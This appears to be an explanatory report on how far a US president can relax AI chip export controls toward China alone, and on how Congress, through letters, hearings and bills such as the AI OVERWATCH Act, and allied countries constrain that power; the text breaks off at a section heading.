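# Congressional and allied constraints on a US president's ability to trade away chip controls

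## What can a president change about chip controls alone?

Chip controls are US rules that require a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the machines and software that make them, to China and some other countries. The first broad set dates from October 2022, and two administrations have since widened, narrowed and rewritten the controls. The executive branch wrote almost all of them as regulations under a general grant of power from Congress, so a president can loosen most of them alone and can offer to do so in a bargain with China.

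Congress may soon limit that freedom. Members want to write parts of the controls into statute, and as of 5 December 2026 three bills (the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act) were close to joining the annual defence bill, but none was law. The Netherlands and Japan already limit it, because some of the key chipmaking machines come from those countries, which license them under their own laws.

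### What the controls cover and who runs them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls and grants the licences. It defines a controlled AI processor mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside a processor and supplies it with data. The rules also cover many of the machines that deposit, etch and print circuits on silicon, and some chip design software. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence.

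Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so rules that covered only shipments from the US would miss them. BIS therefore uses the foreign direct product rule, which claims US control over a foreign-made good if specified US technology or software went directly into making it, or if the factory's essential equipment is a product of such technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the claim covers nearly every advanced chip, including one that a Chinese firm designs and a Taiwanese firm makes. Its statutory basis is a phrase in the U.S. Code covering exports "by United States persons or by foreign persons". BIS writes these rules too and chooses which countries to exempt, so it can change their reach as easily as it can change the other chip controls.

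### How BIS decides a licence application

BIS normally sets a review policy in advance for each type of good and destination. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant shows good reason to approve it, while under case-by-case review they start without favoring approval or denial.

An exporter applies to BIS, which passes the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Under an executive order of December 1995 that is still in force, each department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and silence counts as no objection. If they disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee, whose chair comes from Commerce and decides after hearing the others. A department that objects can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a cabinet-level board, and finally to the president. Congress has let the Operating Committee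 settle a few subjects by majority vote, including jet-engine hot sections and "emerging or foundational technology". Otherwise, it endorsed the 1995 procedure only as a "sense of Congress", which has no legal force.

The other departments' power to hold back exports is doubtful. In November 2026 The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals for Nvidia's H200 AI chip. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two of them said he had in some cases told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. These accounts are anonymous, but nothing in the procedure makes them implausible, since every official in the chain works for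 the president, who also hears the last appeal.

### What Congress delegated and what it kept

The power to change chip controls comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which covers civilian goods with military uses. The Act says the president "shall control" exports of items under US jurisdiction, but mostly leaves open which items and how strictly. It allows the Secretary of Commerce to keep lists of goods and of foreign persons, require licences, attach conditions to them, suspend or revoke them, and create exceptions (50 U.S.C. § 4813). The secretary may also tell a single company by "specific notice" that it needs a licence, and may take any other necessary action that the law does not forbid. The secretary can use these powers to loosen controls as easily as to tighten them, and the next section of the Act calls for officials to set criteria for removing items from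 the control list as well as for adding them.

ECRA's stated aims include protecting US technological advances, particularly from countries that may threaten national security, and strengthening the US industrial base. A critic of relaxing controls could invoke either aim, but a defender of chip sales could invoke the second just as well, and the Act does not rank them.

Congress kept little control over changes to the export regulations. Section 4821(c) in the U.S. Code requires the president to notify the Senate banking committee and the House foreign affairs committee before amending the regulations, and to explain the proposed amendment. It sets no waiting period and gives neither committee a vote. ECRA has stricter rules for countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism. Congress must receive 30 days' notice before certain licences are issued for those countries,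 with an analysis of the military effect. To take a country off the list, the president must either certify that its leadership and policies have fundamentally changed or report to Congress 45 days ahead. China is not on the list, so these stricter rules don't apply to it.

Courts do little to constrain a president's changes to chip controls. The Administrative Procedure Act is the general statute that makes US agencies publish draft rules, take comments and defend their decisions before a judge. Section 4821(a) exempts ECRA functions from those requirements, with narrow exceptions for penalty cases. The U.S. Code contained nearly the same sentence under the Export Administration Act of 1979, which the National Academies described as the only major export control statute with such an exemption. A plaintiff can still argue that an official broke the Constitution or acted wholly outside the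 statute, but judges seldom accept such claims against a power this broad. Courts did strike down the tariffs that President Trump imposed under a separate emergency-powers law, and China's tariff commission cited that ruling in November 2026 when it reserved the right to adjust its own tariffs. A US export concession is much less likely to be struck down.

### Four ways to relax a control

The most formal way to change chip controls is to issue a new rule. BIS doesn't have to publish a draft or take comments first, so a rule can take effect the day it appears. It lasts until another rule replaces it, which can happen just as fast. On 16 November 2026, BIS used the same power to tighten controls, issuing an interim final rule on foreign data centres that give remote access to controlled computing (described by the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing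 Capabilities*, 2026).

Granting licences draws less notice because it changes no published text. Records that a House committee released in November 2026 show approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". BIS can suspend or revoke a licence at any time, but this only stops later shipments and does not recover chips already in a Chinese data centre, so in this respect licences can be the hardest form of relaxation to undo.

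A suspension stops a rule from applying for a fixed time without repealing it. It takes one short notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. When the time runs out, the control returns unless BIS acts again, so the other side has a reason to keep its part of the bargain.

Non-enforcement is the quickest of the four options because it needs only an official's word. It is also the least secure, because the rule still binds exporters, and a later official, or the same one after a dispute with Beijing, can start enforcing it again without notice. A company that shipped chips relying on such a promise could face penalties years later. A president would also have a weaker legal basis for declining to enforce a statute than a regulation.

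### Design software, May to July 2025

In April 2025 China suspended exports of rare earths and related magnets, which carmakers, chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, partly to retaliate against US tariffs. The US response included a new control on chip-design software. On 23 May BIS wrote to Cadence, one of the three firms that dominate the field. The letter required a licence for Cadence's design software and technology whenever a party to the deal was in China or was a Chinese military end user anywhere, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025). Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and withdrew its financial guidance the same day (Synopsys, 2025). Siemens received one too. Together the three firms held more than 70% of the Chinese market for chip-design software. BIS published no rule, because ECRA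 allows it to notify companies individually.

Negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June. On 27 June China's commerce ministry confirmed an exchange in which China would review and approve export applications for controlled items such as rare earths and the US would cancel its restrictive measures, according to S&P Global's *China, US establish trade framework for 'controlled item' exports* (2025). On 2 July, 40 days after the control on Cadence began, BIS wrote to the firms again and rescinded the requirements with immediate effect. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025) quotes Siemens as saying it had resumed sales by 3 July.

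Business Day's *US lifts chip software, ethane curbs as China trade war eases* (2025) quotes a person familiar with the US government's discussions, who told Reuters that Washington had "escalated to de-escalate", adding restrictions so that China would back off on rare earths. The same person expected a return to the position of February and March. On that reading, the US added the restrictions as a bargaining chip and gave up nothing it had held before the dispute. The older controls on processors and machines stayed in place.

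### The affiliates rule, September 2025 to January 2027

The Entity List originally covered only the organisations it named, so a listed firm could try to buy through a subsidiary. On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the affiliates rule, which took effect immediately. It automatically extended the restrictions to any entity in which one or more listed firms held a combined stake of at least 50%, directly or indirectly. On 9 October China announced broad new controls on rare earths, which affected far more than its trade with the US.

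Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent revealed in a television interview on 30 October that the affiliates rule was part of the deal, and ArentFox Schiff (2025), a law firm, was somewhat surprised that the news had not come from BIS. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), on 1 November. The US would suspend the rule for a year from 10 November. China would suspend its October controls worldwide and issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, according to NCC Washington Report's *President Trump Announces Trade and Economic Deal with China* (2025). The fact sheet also claimed that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on these minerals, which was an overstatement because China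 paused its October measures for a year and kept the power to bring them back.

For the eleven days between the interview and the formal suspension, exporters had a cabinet member's assurance, but the rule was still in force. The training firm ECTI, in *BIS Imposes One Year Suspension of the Affiliates Rule*, described the November notice as formalising an announced pause on enforcement. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, warned companies that the rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS took further action.

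After meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent announced on 23 September 2026 that the United States and China would extend their truce by two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) appeared on 9 November, the day the suspension was due to end, and moved the end date to 10 January 2027. BIS left the public comments on the affiliates rule for later rulemaking, which keeps the rule in reserve.

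China extended its pause on the rare-earth controls to the same date, 10 January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026) reports that, for the same period, Beijing also held off a 24% tariff on US goods, special port fees, and measures against 27 US firms on two blacklists. A separate Chinese ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the US was due to return after 27 November, but China postponed it until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

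The extension kept the rule from returning but did not make the concession permanent. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) quotes Bessent explaining the short extension as time to explore "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things". In the meantime, either side can end the truce every couple of months by letting it expire.

The affiliates rule was six weeks old when the US suspended it, and the software letters were also recent. Trading the rule away did not change the performance limits on AI chips. The two cases show that a president can exchange export controls for minerals within weeks, but they are weaker evidence that a president would exchange core controls such as those limits.

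### The H200 rule of January 2026

After Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review from 15 January 2026 for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, at roughly 15,800 and 4,800, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell B200, at about 36,000 and 8,000, still faces a presumption of denial. The chip must already have been on sale in the US. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay US orders or divert factory capacity from US customers, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to US customers. It must also show that the buyer is not a military user and screens remote users, and an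 independent US laboratory must test a sample of every shipment on US soil. The easier policy covers only exports from the US to end users in China and Macau, so shipments from third countries and sales to Chinese-owned firms elsewhere still face a presumption of denial. This policy is the starting point for the bills now before Congress.

A president can act alone to lift a US barrier to chip exports, but deliveries also require a willing American seller and a willing Chinese government. After the US approved exports of Nvidia's H200 to China, Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Beijing held back its own import approvals while chips piled up in Hong Kong, and in November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these sales, according to Stanciuc.

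### Two senses of "trade away"

The US traded the software letters and the affiliates rule for minerals and a truce. It relaxed the H200 control for money, with Nvidia agreeing to give the US Treasury 25% of its H200 revenue from China. ECRA forbids any fee for processing a licence application, which may explain why the money is collected another way. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that a US tariff on chips of the same performance was introduced alongside the rule, and the compulsory laboratory test brings Taiwanese-made chips into the country, where a tariff can apply.

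Trading away chip controls can also mean relaxing them in return for commitments about AI itself, such as Chinese limits on dangerous systems. This bargain is harder to police than one for soybean purchases or mineral shipments, which show up in monthly statistics and which either side can stop if the other defaults. A promise about how laboratories train or release AI models is difficult to verify, and the chips would stay in China if China broke the promise.

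The US has not yet relaxed chip controls in exchange for AI commitments. At the September 2026 summit in Washington, the two governments discussed a formal AI dialogue and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents alongside the trade talks, but they attached no chip concession to those discussions. Two months later, in the week of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen where the AI dialogue was due to resume, BIS issued its remote-access rule. That timing is hard to reconcile with a plan to offer chips for AI commitments, unless the new rule was itself meant to be traded away, as the software letters apparently were.

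## How have members of Congress fought the relaxations?

ECRA gives Congress little say over chip controls, so members who opposed the relaxations of 2025 first wrote letters. When the letters failed, they wrote bills and tried to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

### Letters on the H20, July to September 2025

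Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market, with performance just under the US limits. The Trump administration barred its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, objected in an 18 July letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that the chip significantly outperformed anything Chinese firms were mass-producing and asked how Commerce would handle licence applications, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025).

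Democrats sent several letters of their own. Five senior senators, including Elizabeth Warren and minority leader Chuck Schumer, told Lutnick on 28 July of their "grave concern", according to Senator Mark Warner's office (2025). The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) wrote that they no longer trusted the administration to follow the interagency review that Congress had laid down in ECRA. Their complaint was legally weak because Congress had endorsed most of the procedure only in non-binding language. Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked what, if anything, the administration had sought and secured from China in return for the chips.

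Trump confirmed on 11 August that, in return for the relaxations, Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China. Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025) described the arrangement as potentially unconstitutional. Moolenaar warned against a precedent that "incentivizes the Government to grant licenses", Axios (2025) reported. On 15 August, six Democratic senators asked Trump to reverse the decision, arguing that the fee might break US statutes and possibly the Constitution, according to Senator Mark Warner's office (2025).

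The administration kept both the sales and the revenue share. In late August Moolenaar offered Lutnick a fallback called a rolling technical threshold (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*, 2025). The US would sell China chips only slightly better than the best China could make at scale, and would hold China's total AI computing power to 10% of America's. BIS did not adopt this either, and set fixed performance limits in its later H200 rule. The senators' legal objection may have had some effect, because the government's share of H200 revenue appears to come through a tariff instead of a fee.

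Democrats tried to bring Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, before lawmakers. No Republican would join them, and the effort had fizzled by late September, according to Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025).

### The GAIN AI Act and the first Trump–Xi meeting

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the first serious attempt to write a limit into law. His GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve US customers before exporting to China. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, included it in his manager's amendment to the NDAA, the package of additions that the senator in charge of a bill assembles for the floor. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, urged Republican senators to remove it. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* explains that officials thought the measure would undermine their plan to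 flood world markets with American chips and conflict with the recent China sales. The Senate kept the measure and passed its version of the NDAA in October by a vote of 77 to 20, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Scott Advances Housing, National Security, and Supply Chain Wins in NDAA*.

Before Trump met Xi in South Korea at the end of that month, members of Congress warned him against offering Blackwell chips, and the deal that followed did not include them. The warnings may have helped, but the administration was itself divided. Officials fought over Huang's request that Trump raise AI chip sales with Xi, then rejected it, according to Axios' *White House moves to block bill restricting AI chip exports* (2025).

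In November White House officials phoned key House and Senate members, including House majority leader Steve Scalise, and told them to oppose GAIN AI. By then the two chambers' leaders were settling the final defence bill in private, so the White House needed to persuade only a few people, and the leaders dropped the measure. The Senate passed the final bill on 17 December and Trump signed it the next day, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Scott Highlights Banking Wins in FY26 NDAA, Condemns CCP Influence* (2025). The vote was again 77 to 20, which suggests that few senators cared enough about GAIN AI to oppose the bill without it.

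### The H200 approval and the AI OVERWATCH Act

Trump approved H200 sales that same month. Warren led another Democratic letter, signed by Schumer, Ron Wyden and others. They reminded Lutnick that at his confirmation hearing he had wanted China to "stop using our tools to compete with us", and demanded answers by 19 December, according to Senator Wyden's office. Moolenaar wrote on 12 December, disputing the commercial argument for the sales. He said that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, still lagged significantly and that its flagship chip seemed to have been made in Taiwan and South Korea, according to the House Select Committee on China's summary of the letter.

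The more important response came on 19 December from Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls. He introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress advance notice of AI chip sales to adversaries and 30 days to object, much as it has for arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). BIS put the H200 rule into force on 15 January 2026. Six days later, Mast's committee approved his bill 42 to 2, with one member voting present. The committee's version would also ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years.

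In the days before the vote, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill online. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes posts with the same phrases and, in two cases, the same typo. Several of the accounts had ties to a public relations firm that had previously run undisclosed paid campaigns. Mast blamed Nvidia, but nobody has established whether anyone paid for the posts, or who, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection. The campaign did not sway the committee, where most party colleagues of the bill's co-sponsors voted for it.

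The January rule's certificate about US orders is close to what Congress had asked for in the GAIN AI bill. The administration thus accepted a version of the bill's condition a month after defeating it, but BIS can drop the certificate at will.

### Three bills in one defence bill

Supporters of chip controls advanced two bills in the House in the spring. The Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 in March to approve the Chip Security Act, which would require tracking of advanced chips, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). In April the committee advanced the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

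Banks and Warren meanwhile lobbied for all three bills to go into the Senate's NDAA, and in July Wicker put them in his manager's amendment. Their inclusion required cutting the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on the website of Banks's office. If the period began when the bill became law in December 2026, a two-year ban would last until a few weeks before Trump leaves office, but an 18-month ban would end in June 2028, leaving him about seven months to allow sales.

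The administration had still not publicly stated a view on the bills at that point. China's government had condemned them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The defence bill then stalled on 14 July, when Senate Democrats voted against opening debate because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost. Their vote also delayed the bill's chip measures, although Democrats were the party that most wanted to restrain Trump on chips. In late August three conservative organisations, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, asked Speaker Mike Johnson and Scalise to keep the chip measures in the final text. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant 2026) reported that the White House and the technology industry opposed all of these measures. By mid-October the full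 House had passed its NDAA but the Senate had only a committee version, judging by the texts that Cooper and Burke (2026) compared in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*.

### Xi's visit to Washington, September 2026

Schumer, Warren and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, held a press conference on 23 September, during Xi's state visit, to demand votes on the bills. Schumer called Trump "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls". Warren wanted Congress to set the policy by statute and Huang to be kept out of the negotiations. Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, replied that the same Democrats had done nothing while the Biden administration let critical technologies flow abroad, and that Trump had built "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history".

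No vote followed, since the defence bill had to wait until after the November elections. The two governments kept chip concessions out of their AI talks, as the Democrats wanted, but that is hard to attribute to the press conference. An offer of more H200s would have achieved little, because Beijing was already holding back imports of the chip and, as Roll Call noted, these sales had brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter.

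### The December agreement

The support of Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, mattered because he chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. On 3 December he signalled support for the bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include it in the defense bill and expected to release the text within days.

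The reported compromise keeps the 18-month Blackwell ban and the 30-day review of other advanced chip licences. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act to require firms such as ASML to get US permission before servicing restricted machines in China, which an earlier version would have banned outright. They also added language from Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, on Chinese firms that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres.

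As of 5 December this was an agreement among leaders, and neither chamber had voted on it. The full Senate passed GAIN AI in 2025, but negotiators dropped it in the final talks. The 2026 package is better placed because the leaders who conduct those talks have accepted it and it has strong committee votes in the House. To veto it, Trump would have to reject the whole defence bill. He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, over other matters, and Congress overrode him.

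### The case against the bills

The main argument for selling chips, which Sacks made and Nvidia shares, is that tight controls push China to build its own industry, so that Huawei and its domestic rival Cambricon gain customers while American firms lose revenue. If Chinese AI runs on American chips instead, they argue, the US keeps some leverage over it.

Critics reply that China's factories cannot make enough advanced chips for its AI companies, so imports add to Chinese computing power and do not simply replace Huawei's products. Khawam calculates that the January rule's volume cap would let China buy nearly 900,000 chips of H200 strength, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. Beijing's behaviour also counts against the theory that sales keep China dependent on American chips. It told companies to avoid the H20 and restricted H200 imports, and the vice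 chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association said in January that buying Nvidia chips would not weaken China's determination to innovate independently. However, Beijing's restrictions also slightly help the case for allowing sales, because permitting exports does limited harm if few chips arrive.

A second objection concerns the president's authority. When a social media post called AI OVERWATCH an assault on presidential power, Sacks replied "Correct." Supporters answer that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and that the president controls exports only because Congress delegated that power. The White House has also resisted rules from within the executive branch. In March 2026 Commerce drafted rules for wider oversight of chip exports, and a senior White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect Trump's policy of encouraging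 exports (*Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*, 2026).

Industry groups have focused on foreign buyers' trust in American products. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a letter to congressional leaders in September 2026. The groups argued that even "creating the impression of deepening U.S. government control over American technology is harmful", because foreign buyers would distrust tracked chips. They also feared that the MATCH Act would damage diplomacy with allies. The worry about buyers is reasonable, since Beijing had cited security concerns when it discouraged H20 purchases. But the argument is harder for Nvidia to make now that it has announced, on 30 November, that cloud-computing customers outside the US must install its own software, which can track processors for US government audits. Supporters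 of the Chip Security Act can also cite Huang's admission, three days later, that smugglers are getting Nvidia-powered computers into China.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, opposes the chip measures. Its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) went to the leaders of both armed services committees in October. Other opponents argued on procedural grounds. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged members to leave the chip provisions out of the defence bill to avoid harming the AI chip industry. Members who support the provisions can reply that almost no other export control legislation is likely to reach the president's desk.

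Companies' interests differ because chipmakers profit from sales to China, while AI developers compete with the Chinese firms that would use the chips. Anthropic stayed out of the industry campaign against the 2026 bills, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared chip exports to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Amazon and Microsoft had liked the revised GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers like them priority and exempted some trusted companies from licences.

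### Lobbying money and public opinion

Banks gave the most specific figure for lobbying when he told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against GAIN AI. Faisal quotes the exchange, in which Banks also accused Huang of now claiming to support the legislation. The sum is an opponent's allegation and is hard to check, because US lobbying disclosures list a company's total spending and the subjects it lobbied on but don't break spending down by bill. The White House's phone calls probably mattered more than the money in 2025, since they reached the leaders who decided what stayed in the bill.

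Polling shows majority support for the restrictions, though less than their supporters claim. Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports two results from the Ronald Reagan Institute's annual defence survey, published on 3 December 2026. Respondents preferred a chip trade policy that prevents China from gaining a military advantage in AI to one that lets American firms sell their technology abroad, by 64% to 24%. When asked directly about strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China, they favoured them by a narrower margin, 57% to 36%. Banks cited the survey as showing that more than 60% of Americans oppose sending China the highest-end chips, but that figure comes from the broader question, which invites agreement by mentioning a Chinese military advantage.

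### Codifying the president's policy, or restraining him

The bills' Republican sponsors present them as support for Trump. BIS already refuses to license Blackwell chips for China, so the sponsors can describe a ban as writing his policy into law. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) described the committee's text as codifying existing controls. American Compass praised AI OVERWATCH as "how America First policy looks". Democrats support the same text because they think Trump will trade the controls away unless a law stops him.

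Each description is accurate for a different part of the package. The Blackwell ban would change nothing at first and would constrain Trump only if he later wanted to allow sales. Congressional review of H200 licences would limit a policy that he chose and announced himself. The Republican description also lets members vote for the bills without openly voting against the president. It is less persuasive to the White House, which would lose the option of relaxing the ban even if it has no plans to do so now.

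The parties also disagree about who is at fault. In January 2026 a spokeswoman for Jefferson Shreve, an Indiana Republican, said his BIS STRENGTH Act would give the administration the staff it needed to make informed decisions. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, blamed the administration for BIS's loss of career experts over the previous year, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). The parties still differed at the December hearing, as Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) shows. Scott spoke mostly about smuggling and whether companies could be trusted to obey the law, and said of chips reaching China that the "door must be slammed shut". Warren asked why the government had allowed Nvidia to put profit first, and tied the issue to her wider plan to rein in AI development,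 which few Republicans on the committee would support.

### The Nvidia hearings and the Lutnick subpoena

Republican chairmen were questioning Huang fourteen months after Democrats failed to get him before Congress. The questioning followed reports in November 2026 about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer suspected of diverting chips to China. Officials believed Lutnick was delaying action against the company. Bessent said on television that the Treasury and other departments had agreed to blacklist it but that Commerce "has the pen" (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*).

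House investigators questioned Huang privately for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee heard him in public two days later. In his opening statement to the committee, he denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold advanced chips to companies that diverted them (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that under questioning he conceded that smuggling was happening but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Scott demanded that the company preserve all its records on the matter, and he and Warren were both open to subpoenaing its board.

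At the hearing, Kim also said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had testified the day before that he had direct access to shape export rules before Commerce issued them, and that he had shared drafts with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. If Kim's account of the testimony is right, a regulated company and its Chinese customers had more influence over the rules than the congressional committees, which ECRA entitles only to notice and an explanation.

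Lutnick had also agreed to testify but then backed out, Bragg (2026) reported on 2 December in *GOP senator floats Lutnick subpoena after he backs out of testimony*. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, pressed for a subpoena. After negotiations with Scott and some White House involvement, Lutnick promised to appear on 17 December, and the committee authorised Scott to issue a subpoena if he broke the promise. Nobody audibly opposed the motion. A subpoena has limited force against a cabinet member because the Justice Department, which also answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute anyone who defies it. The threat worked here because senators from Lutnick's own party made it.

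Some policy did tighten during the scandal. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed, and on 16 November BIS issued its rule on remote access to chips abroad. Senators of both parties had been raising the problem of remote access for months, and McCormick's language also addresses it. The timing suggests that congressional pressure played a part, although Bessent and other officials had been pushing for action on Megaspeed within the government. The clearest result of the hearings may be Scott's endorsement of the three bills, which came shortly before he opened the session with Huang.

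*Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that some members have talked of going further, by removing Lutnick's authority over export controls, withholding money from his department or forcing him from office. A White House official said that Trump had complete confidence in Lutnick. In January Democrats take control of both chambers and will be able to call hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican help, which could make a future chip concession embarrassing and slow. Cutting BIS's funds would be a clumsy way to stop a concession, because the bureau's officials also enforce the controls.

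Congress has an informal veto over arms sales that it lacks over chip exports. The State Department privately tells the relevant committees about a planned sale before sending the legally required formal notice, and it generally waits if a committee's chairman or senior minority member places a hold. The department cooperates partly to avoid public fights and partly because Congress might otherwise pass stricter laws. The Commerce Department does not have to notify Congress of individual chip licences for China, so members have no comparable chance to object. Even for arms sales, the administration can ignore a hold. In February 2025 the Trump administration bypassed one and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in sales to Israel, which left opponents with a joint resolution of disapproval that the president could veto.

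## How would Congress block licences to sell AI chips to China?

Congress currently gets no formal notice of licences to sell AI chips to China. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require that notice and give Congress a month to object before each licence takes effect. Later versions would also temporarily ban sales of the most advanced chips. Congressional leaders had not published the compromise text by 5 December 2026, so the earlier drafts are the best guide to how the act would work.

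H.R. 6875 is the version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* that Brian Mast introduced in the House in December 2025. It would add a section to ECRA on exports of AI chips to "countries of concern", which are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro.

### Which chips and buyers the House bill covers

H.R. 6875 would cover every chip in the categories that BIS already uses for AI processors and the computers that contain them, along with anything functionally equivalent. It also has numerical tests, and a chip needs to meet only one of them:

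- total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more
- TPP of 2,400 or more, with a performance density of at least 1.6
- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a performance density of at least 3.2
- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, bandwidth to other chips of at least 1,100, or at least 1,700 for the two together

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density tests, a company could stay below the main threshold by selling small, efficient chips that buyers could then combine in large numbers.

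The H200 exceeds the first threshold by a factor of more than three. The bandwidth test would cover Nvidia's H20, which has a TPP of just under 2,400 but memory bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second. The bill exempts chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as graphics cards for gaming.

BIS could not change these thresholds for the purposes of the Act until 18 months after the administration had delivered a national security strategy to Congress. The Operating Committee would also have to approve the change by majority vote, so Defense, State and Energy could outvote Commerce. The vote would constrain BIS, but it would be a weak check on the president, who can tell all four departments how to vote.

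Sellers would need a licence for any buyer that is located or headquartered in a country of concern, or whose ultimate parent is. A Chinese company could not avoid the rule by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS also could not issue a general licence, a standing permission to export without individual applications. A president could still promise China access to H200-class chips, but BIS would have to approve the sales one application at a time.

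The bill would loosen one control. American companies that BIS designates as trusted could send advanced chips to their own data centres abroad without a licence, as long as the destination was not a country of concern. They would have to keep most of their computing power in the US, limit ownership by entities from countries of concern to 10%, and undergo yearly audits or attest to their compliance.

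### What Congress would receive before a sale

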